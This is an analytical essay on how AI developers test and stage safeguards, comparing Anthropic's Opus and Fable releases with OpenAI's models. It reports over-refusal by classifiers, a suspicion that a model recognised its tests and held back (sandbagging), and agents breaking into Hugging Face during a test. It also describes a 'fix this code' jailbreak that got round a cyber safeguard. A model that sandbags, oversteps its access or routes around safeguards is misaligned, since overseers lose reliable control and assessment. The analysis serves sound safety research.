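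This count is a poor guide to the false positive rate. It includes only people who filed a public report, and it can't be divided by the number of requests users made. It also covers all of April, although Opus 4.7 came out on the 16th, and such complaints had been increasing since October 2025. Some of them concern biology, which Anthropic covers with other classifiers. The reports show that the safeguards blocked harmless work, but the true rate could be one request in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

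Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, could see blocks across its customers because it passes Anthropic's error messages on to them. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone replying for Cursor wrote that the filters were noticeably stricter than on Opus 4.6 and that there were "a lot of false positives on legit code". In another thread, *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a user had asked the model to correct the text encoding of more than 160 files, a task with no obvious value to an attacker. The model identified the files and began the repairs before Anthropic's system blocked it.

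Anthropic publishes how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics. The Opus 4.8 card reports 0.31% for Opus 4.7 and 0.36% for Opus 4.8 without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). But Anthropic measured these rates before it added the probes and classifiers that run on public models, so they include the model's own refusals but not the blocks that users were complaining about.

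Complaints continued after Anthropic had months to adjust. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that on 31 October, Opus 5.5 began refusing checks that a former writer for the site was running on his own software. He switched to Opus 4.8 and carried on. He suspected a new rule in Claude Code, so a classifier may not have caused the refusals.

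### Why rare misuse makes false positives common

Suppose that a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and that a classifier catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

100 × 0.99 + 999,900 × 0.01 = 99 + 9,999 = 10,098

requests, of which 99 are harmful. More than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. To improve on this, the developer mainly has to reduce the rate of false positives, since the classifier already catches nearly everything harmful.

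| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,098 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 199 | 50% |

Even a low rate of false positives can annoy people who use a model for long jobs. In Anthropic's earlier trial on real traffic, its weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests. If each request in a 200-request coding session independently had a 0.05% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5%. In practice, blocks cluster among certain users. Someone studying malware may be blocked every day while someone planning a holiday never is, so a low average can hide a heavy burden on people who defend computers.

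The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from a public trial. The classifier in the example misses one harmful request, which is among the 989,902 it didn't flag. If staff read 10,000 of those at random, they have about a 1% chance of finding it. A developer can therefore learn a lot about false positives from public use, because blocked users complain and staff can review the flagged requests. It learns much less about missed attacks unless it looks for them another way, such as by investigating accounts already under suspicion.

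### Monitoring the Mythos Preview partners

Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners, who were allowed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, could supply some of the missing evidence. These users were very different from the public, since most of their requests concerned hacking but hardly any of the users had bad intentions.

The probes are meant to recognise exploit-writing, so they should fire when a partner writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. On the public service this would count as a false positive, because the user meant no harm. The partners' sessions therefore give Anthropic a collection of real exploits, written with a Mythos-class model, for testing the probes. Anthropic could count the exploits the probes missed to estimate how many attacks the safeguards would let through on the stronger model. Opus 4.7 could not provide such a collection, because it so rarely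 finished an exploit.

The estimate would probably be too optimistic. Partners had permission to do this work, so they had no reason to disguise it, while a criminal would split it up or present it as something else.

Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview card that its findings would inform future models and their safeguards. It published the card on the day it announced the programme, too early to include any results from the partners' use. In October it began moving the Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier, where it says they do not need new approval for current models.

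### A looser rule on Opus 5

Opus 5 came out on 24 July, more than six weeks after Fable 5, so it could not have influenced Fable 5's original safeguards. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which made it suitable for trying a looser rule before applying that rule to a stronger model.

According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the most important change in practice was that Opus 5 let all users look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic had already classed flaw-finding as permitted on Opus 4.8, so it is a little odd to call this new. But users may well have noticed a difference, because the safeguards on Opus 4.8 had blocked nearly all of CyberGym and Fable 5 had a wider safety margin.

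The distinction is sensible because programmers normally have the source code of their own software, while someone searching a compiled program is more likely to be examining somebody else's. The classifier also only has to identify the type of file, not infer the user's intentions. The distinction is less useful for open-source software, because attackers and defenders can both get the source code. OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw, is open source.

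Anthropic later applied a similar rule to Fable 5.1, allowing some searching for flaws. This is the clearest case of Anthropic trying a rule on a weaker model and then using it on a stronger one. However, the rule concerns how much to allow, and one that is convenient for honest users on Opus 5 could still give an attacker considerably more help on Fable 5.1.

### What carried over to Fable 5

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said that what it learned from real use "will help us work towards" a broad release of Mythos-class models. Six weeks later, it described the safeguards on Opus 4.8 as improved but did not attribute the improvement to any specific lesson. The cyber section of the Opus 4.8 system card has no figures from live use, such as the number of blocked requests, successful appeals or jailbreaks. Opus 4.8 had been in public use for only twelve days when Anthropic released Fable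 5, so any lessons that took time to collect must have come from Opus 4.7.

Some features of Fable 5's safeguards predate the trial, so they can't be lessons from it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had already defined the three categories of cyber misuse and decided which ones it would probably block.

The fallback is a more plausible response to the April complaints, which were mainly about false positives, though Anthropic has not said that they led to it. When Opus 4.7 blocked a programmer, they got an error message and had to find another model. Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, so a person with a harmless question usually still gets an answer, which makes a false positive less disruptive. This requires a capable weaker model with working safeguards of its own, and Anthropic had just released one.

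Another of Fable 5's safeguards went badly wrong at launch. It restricted help with developing leading language models, and users could not see when it was acting. This safeguard was not among those that Anthropic listed for Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden safeguard to release Fable 5 quickly, because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses and making it robust takes time.

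Users objected, and within days Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8 that it used for hacking and biology. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. If Anthropic had announced the restriction on Opus 4.8 first, it would probably have heard the same objections before Fable 5 came out.

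## Fable 5: the safeguards applied to the stronger model

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced about 150 new members of Project Glasswing. It said everyone else still had to wait because releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would require highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later, 54 days after Opus 4.7, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

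Anthropic did not build the safeguards in that week. By 5 June, bounty hunters had already made about 100,000 attempts to break a very similar set. Anthropic says that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards. The biggest change was probably in how many false positives it would accept. On 2 June, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but in the Fable 5 system card it says it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and left precision for later.

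### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Glasswing partners get it without the cyber safeguards. Without them, the model is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview on most of Anthropic's hacking tests and far stronger than Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that in the Firefox test the model produced full working exploits in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Neither it nor any other model the institute had tried could finish a newer simulation with basic defences such as antivirus software.

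Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of two cyber risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The upper tier is for models that can run whole cyber operations alone and invent new attacks as they go. Anthropic chose to add the safeguards because the model had scored so highly.

The cyber safeguards use a probe followed by a classifier, the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues had tested on weapons questions. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful hacking exchanges, rewrote them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and kept adding new attacks generated by automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it thinks such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

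When a request is blocked, Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Developers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. An attacker who triggers the block is left with Opus 4.8, which they could have used anyway and which has its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic concludes from this that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

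That conclusion depends on the classifiers firing, and Anthropic based it on tests in which nobody tried to evade them. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had usually done some work before the block.

Fable 5 also has a much wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

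This number is the share of sessions with a fallback, and each session may contain many requests. It covers every topic the classifiers monitor and includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate. Someone who starts 20 sessions a week would average at most one with a fallback, though people who work in security or biology would have more.

### Most of the red-teaming was on Opus 4.8

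Anthropic's launch announcement cites an outside bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI models, held a large public contest on Opus 4.8 and a small private one on Fable 5, so those hours may not have been spent attacking Fable 5. In the public contest, Opus 4.8 had the classifier planned for Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data, but on Opus 4.8's own activations.

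This was the most literal test in the sequence of a stronger model's safeguards on a weaker one. The tasks included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack was probably due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability. The drawback is that the contest left out everything only a Mythos-class model can do.

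| Who attacked | Guarded model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, about five more on a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |

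By the 3/n rule, 1,000 hours of testing on Opus 4.8 without a universal jailbreak gives an upper bound of about one per 330 hours. Participants in the public contest made about 100 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 would amount to 20 hours, giving a much looser bound of about one per seven hours. The pace may well have been different, but there was clearly much less evidence about Fable 5.

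Participants in both contests also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block to try another route, though real attackers might be able to do both.

Anthropic tested the safeguards with its own red-teaming agent, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The agent had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short hacking task, and it could rewind the conversation or divide the task into harmless-looking pieces. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so these percentages are weak evidence about serious attacks. They do suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than the ones the public had been using since April, and that Anthropic's experience with ordinary Opus users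 was therefore gained under considerably weaker safeguards.

The UK institute made the most progress on Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so the institute was testing close to that limit. The institute warns against using the time its jailbreaks took as a measure of robustness, because its testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

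Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. This is compatible with the institute's result if the safeguards stop known jailbreaks but experts can make some progress by developing new ones. Anthropic did not claim more than that. It wanted jailbreaks to be slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

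### Offline after three days

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being taken offline was quick and inexpensive. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the planned release several times without objection.

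Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed early that evening. The controls barred foreign nationals, including many of Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

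Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it wrote patches. The researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Since the model must find a flaw before repairing it, an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

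### How serious was the bypass?

Fortune (2026) reported that officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

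Anthropic told officials that the technique was simple, worked on other models and showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. It later tested other models and reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest model line. Anthropic classed the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocks only because of its safety margin.

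About 100 security professionals took a similar view in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing the models would hurt defenders while Chinese models were improving.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers no uplift, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Amazon used known flaws that lesser models could also find, so the comparison does not show what would happen if someone gave Fable 5 a program with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could spot. If the model patched that flaw on request, the same three words would reveal the kind of vulnerability Anthropic wants to hide from attackers. Anthropic has not reported trying this. Officials had reason to worry about it, but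 the public accounts of their case contain no evidence that it had happened. A few days of testing on harder code could have helped settle the question.

Politics also makes the export controls a poor measure of the jailbreak's severity. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Department of Defense had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Kahn relays an unnamed source's claim that the administration regarded Moussouris as a partisan Democrat, and that Anthropic's choice of her may have inflamed the dispute.

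The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June for a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the second point. It is less clear whether Anthropic fixed the underlying problem, because the 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon described. Even with that technique, if each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even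 chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries, although Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack enough detail to help an attack.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a tool for discussions between companies and governments. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

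Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think the rules underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it. The first criterion is capability gain. If a jailbreak gives an attacker no capability beyond what available tools already provide, assessors stop there and rate it CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

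The scores below come from applying Anthropic's draft rules to what is publicly known about the Amazon finding. They are an illustration, not an official rating.

| Criterion | Facts about the Amazon finding | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | One general request worked on several flaws | Medium to high |
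| Ease of weaponisation | No skill with AI models needed, but some manual work on the output | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | Three ordinary words, reported in the press by 15 June | Full |

On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is zero, so scoring stops at the first row and the finding is CJS-0. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, the capability gain would be above zero, the other three scores would count, and the total could easily reach a medium or high level. Most of the technical disagreement between Anthropic and the government is therefore about capability gain, the criterion that needed the test on harder code.

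The draft is somewhat unclear about whether assessors should score only what the reported jailbreak produced or also what the same technique could produce if others used it. Amazon's finding rates very differently under these two interpretations.

The draft scale also lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris, defending Anthropic, argued that the problem could not be fixed, because finding flaws is part of repairing code. She meant this as a reason to leave Fable 5 alone, but under the draft scale it would support a higher rating.

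Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak could therefore become less severe without the developer repairing anything, because public models had gained the same capability.

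### Blocked defenders and biologists

Stamos and his co-signatories also thought Fable 5 was too restrictive. They wrote that its protections were so aggressive that security professionals were joking about them on launch day. Moussouris argued that defenders need to ask an AI model to fix a bug, explain why the fix matters and write a test that confirms it. In her view, a model that does this has not been jailbroken.

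In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should block. The list covers prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses, which Anthropic had already blocked on Opus, and two milder categories. Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging, repairing known flaws and studying how malware works.

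Anthropic intends to allow many low-risk requests, but its safety margin still blocks a large share of them. Some benign uses also fall inside the margin, though Anthropic does not intend to block them.

The line between low-risk and high-risk searches for flaws will be hard to enforce. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but the classifier's only input is the conversation, which does not show whether those models could find the same flaw. The line also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so Anthropic would have to keep updating the classifier even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

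Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer sure that the narrow block was enough. In one exercise, small teams used Mythos 5 to help design a way to protect crops against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams of specialists. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

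thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of blocked questions as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic has since said that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its defence is that a narrower filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology. That is a reasonable trade for most users, since biologists could still get an answer from Opus 4.8. It is a worse one for medicine, where Anthropic itself expects AI to do the most good.

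### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic introduced its hidden limits on help with building leading language models because it worried about speeding up developers who might make equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), said Fable 5 would still handle these requests but give less effective help. The methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and slightly altering its weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

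A hidden safeguard makes it harder for a developer to learn from use. When a visible classifier blocks the wrong request, the user can complain, and the developer can count the complaint and adjust the classifier. People who receive a quietly weakened answer will probably blame the model or themselves. Researchers who measure Fable 5's abilities could also unknowingly publish results that are too low. Anthropic had dropped the hidden version by 11 June, two days after launch, according to the revised system card.

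### Narrower blocks from August

Anthropic replaced the broad biology filter on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

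Part of the 85% improvement may come from the new classifier being more permissive. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report the rate of missed requests before and after the change.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with looser cyber safeguards, which allowed searches for software flaws much as Opus 5's did. According to Anthropic, requests for break-in tests, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs still went to Opus models. Anthropic loosened the safeguards even though the underlying model had not become safer. In Anthropic's hacking tests, described in the new system card, Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them.

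Anthropic also changed how it described its test results. In June, it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. If "critical" means CJS-4, the top level of the severity scale, the September statement would be true even if testers had found a jailbreak one level lower, which could be universal. The scale describes a single jailbreak more fully, but readers would learn more from a list of what testers found at each level than from a claim about only the highest.

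A third change affected monitoring. At launch, Anthropic required all customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and study false positives. Businesses objected, and in September Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic therefore has less data for detecting attacks that are slow or split across requests by anyone who gains access through those customers.

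### Could the Opus stage have revealed these faults?

The biology filter is the clearest missed opportunity. People asked Opus 4.7 the same questions about symptoms and school biology as they asked Fable 5, so Anthropic could have run the broad filter on Opus traffic without blocking anything and counted how many harmless questions it flagged. Anthropic delivered the narrower version 59 days after Fable 5's launch, which is slightly longer than the time between the launches of Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. To start earlier, Anthropic would have had to know in April that it wanted such a broad filter, and it may not have known.

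Ordinary use of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 was much less likely to expose the "fix this code" bypass, because Anthropic's rules let those models search for flaws. A user who got one of them to find a flaw had no reason to report it as a jailbreak. The bypass became visible only when Fable 5 refused to review code and then agreed to fix it.

The public contest came closer, because it put Fable 5's classifier on Opus 4.8. But Anthropic asked participants to complete attacks, and a patch for a known flaw would have earned them nothing. If Anthropic had instead run the classifier for a few weeks on ordinary users' requests to Opus 4.8, which officials did not regard as a threat, programmers would probably have found the inconsistency quickly, since "fix this code" is one of the most natural things to ask a coding model.

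Expert red-teamers could find some serious weaknesses on the weaker model as well. Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The same strategy could be much more useful to an attacker on Fable 5, which writes such exploits ten times as often without safeguards. It might also fail there, because Fable 5 has its own probe. Anthropic has not said whether anyone tried the strategy on both models, which would directly test whether a jailbreak transfers.

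Testing the safeguards on Opus could not have shown how the government would react to a bypass of a Mythos-class model, because officials were concerned only about models at that level. But Anthropic could have used the 54 days to agree with officials on what kind of jailbreak would justify a suspension and how long the company would have to respond. It began drafting its severity scale only after the suspension.

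## How OpenAI and Google have ordered their releases

Anthropic announced in advance that it would test safeguards on a weaker model. OpenAI released its 2026 models as products in their own right, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company strengthened its safeguards against hacking at every launch from February onwards. Each model therefore served as a trial for the next, whether or not OpenAI intended this. Google first released its newest model to a small group of vetted organisations.

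### Strict safeguards before the danger is certain

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to a model's capability level, High or Critical. If OpenAI can't tell whether a model has reached a level, it can treat the model as if it had. It did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it classed the agent as High in biology as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that level. Later models kept those safeguards. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

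OpenAI took the same precaution against hacking in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A month later it extended that model's safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

| Date | Model | Level for hacking | Safeguards against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | First set for this level |
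| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | High | Extended from GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Probes added |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Stronger refusal training and more monitoring |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High | Same as for GPT-5.6 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Critical | Same as for GPT-6 Astra |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | Stricter default limits |

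If a developer classifies a model as above a capability threshold as a precaution, and the model turns out to be below it, the release serves as a trial of the safeguards. The developer tests the full safeguards with real users, counts false positives and fixes faults, while a jailbreak does limited harm because the model lacks the most dangerous abilities. If the model is actually above the threshold, the safeguards were needed from the start.

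Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and that, if it does, releasing it without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth using as long as the burden on honest users is less than 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. If they would prevent only half of it, the limit is 5 units.

Waiting for proof is also risky because tests can understate a model's abilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. This is a guess, but early safeguards protect against understated test results whatever their cause.

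The drawback is that after an uneventful release, a developer that doesn't know the model's true capabilities can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model had no dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI used the same approach at the next level up, Critical. In August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level for hacking, and it scaled up the testing of its safeguards before it knew. It confirmed the classification on 1 September, two days before release. Starting early gave OpenAI more time to prepare, but no experience of how the safeguards worked in public use.

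### What OpenAI carried over to Astra

Users' requests were probably the most useful thing OpenAI took from its earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that since GPT-5.5 the company has built training exercises from real sessions related to hacking, which are much more realistic than the exercises it used to invent. Its biology training also uses real traffic. OpenAI therefore based Astra's refusal training partly on what people had asked weaker models, which is among the evidence most likely to transfer to a stronger one.

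OpenAI's tests of how models respond to biology requests show that the company adjusts the balance from one model to the next. The tests measure the model's own behaviour, without classifiers.

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

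GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% of the harmless requests. OpenAI cut this to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, though that model was slightly less safe. Astra was much safer, and its rate of wrong refusals rose to only 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside group, found a less favourable balance when it tested Astra with the model's safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%.

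OpenAI also kept its two-stage monitoring. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology or hacking. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. For Astra, OpenAI updated the topic classifiers it had used up to GPT-5.5. It also added probes, which it calls activation classifiers and had first used on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. When a probe fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains new probes for each model, so only the probing method carried over from Sol and Terra to Astra.

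OpenAI tried its collection of known jailbreaks on Astra and found no material regressions. Previously reported hacking jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. But these results were weak evidence about new attacks. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and had to add further protections.

Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much a jailbreak unblocks and how much it impairs the model. OpenAI reports that part of its own automated search took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the outside testers spent, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often such testers would succeed.

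With no classifiers running, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% for GPT-5.5. This is Astra's most prominent result, but the comparison favours Astra because the attacks came from AI models that OpenAI had instructed to break its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply been trained on them. The two older models scored almost the same, which qualifies the claim that safeguards improved at every launch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had mainly improved the classifiers around the model.

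Public use of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have revealed everything that mattered about Astra. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, Sol could find flaws and write parts of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself. The security company Irregular gave both models 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, of which Sol solved 34 and Astra 86.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that OpenAI discovered the break-in only a week later. OpenAI believes from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, but those safeguards weren't in use during the test. Anthropic had a similar gap when its biology filters missed contractors' conversations.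 After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and built a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions. It ran a version of this monitor on Astra inside the company before extending the monitor to customers.

### Passing safeguards down to smaller models

Nineteen days after Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper and less capable. OpenAI classed both as High and gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. GPT-6.1 Terra, another inexpensive model, reached the Critical level and kept Astra's protections, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

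OpenAI thus chooses safeguards largely by level, which is convenient, but two levels are a coarse measure of danger. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol were both rated High, and a safeguard good enough for a model near the bottom of a level could be too weak for one near the top. Terra is an easier case because its safeguards had already run on Astra, which OpenAI says remains better at the most complex coding work.

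### Daybreak and the public version of Astra

OpenAI gives vetted defenders more freedom through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it also calls Daybreak access. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals by verifying their identity. OpenAI lifts some blocks for approved users, but it still monitors them and bans the most dangerous kinds of help.

On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in the programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The first organisations started with the full public safeguards, unlike Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who used Mythos Preview without blocks. This let OpenAI see how Astra's safeguards affected real defenders, but only for a few days before the wider release.

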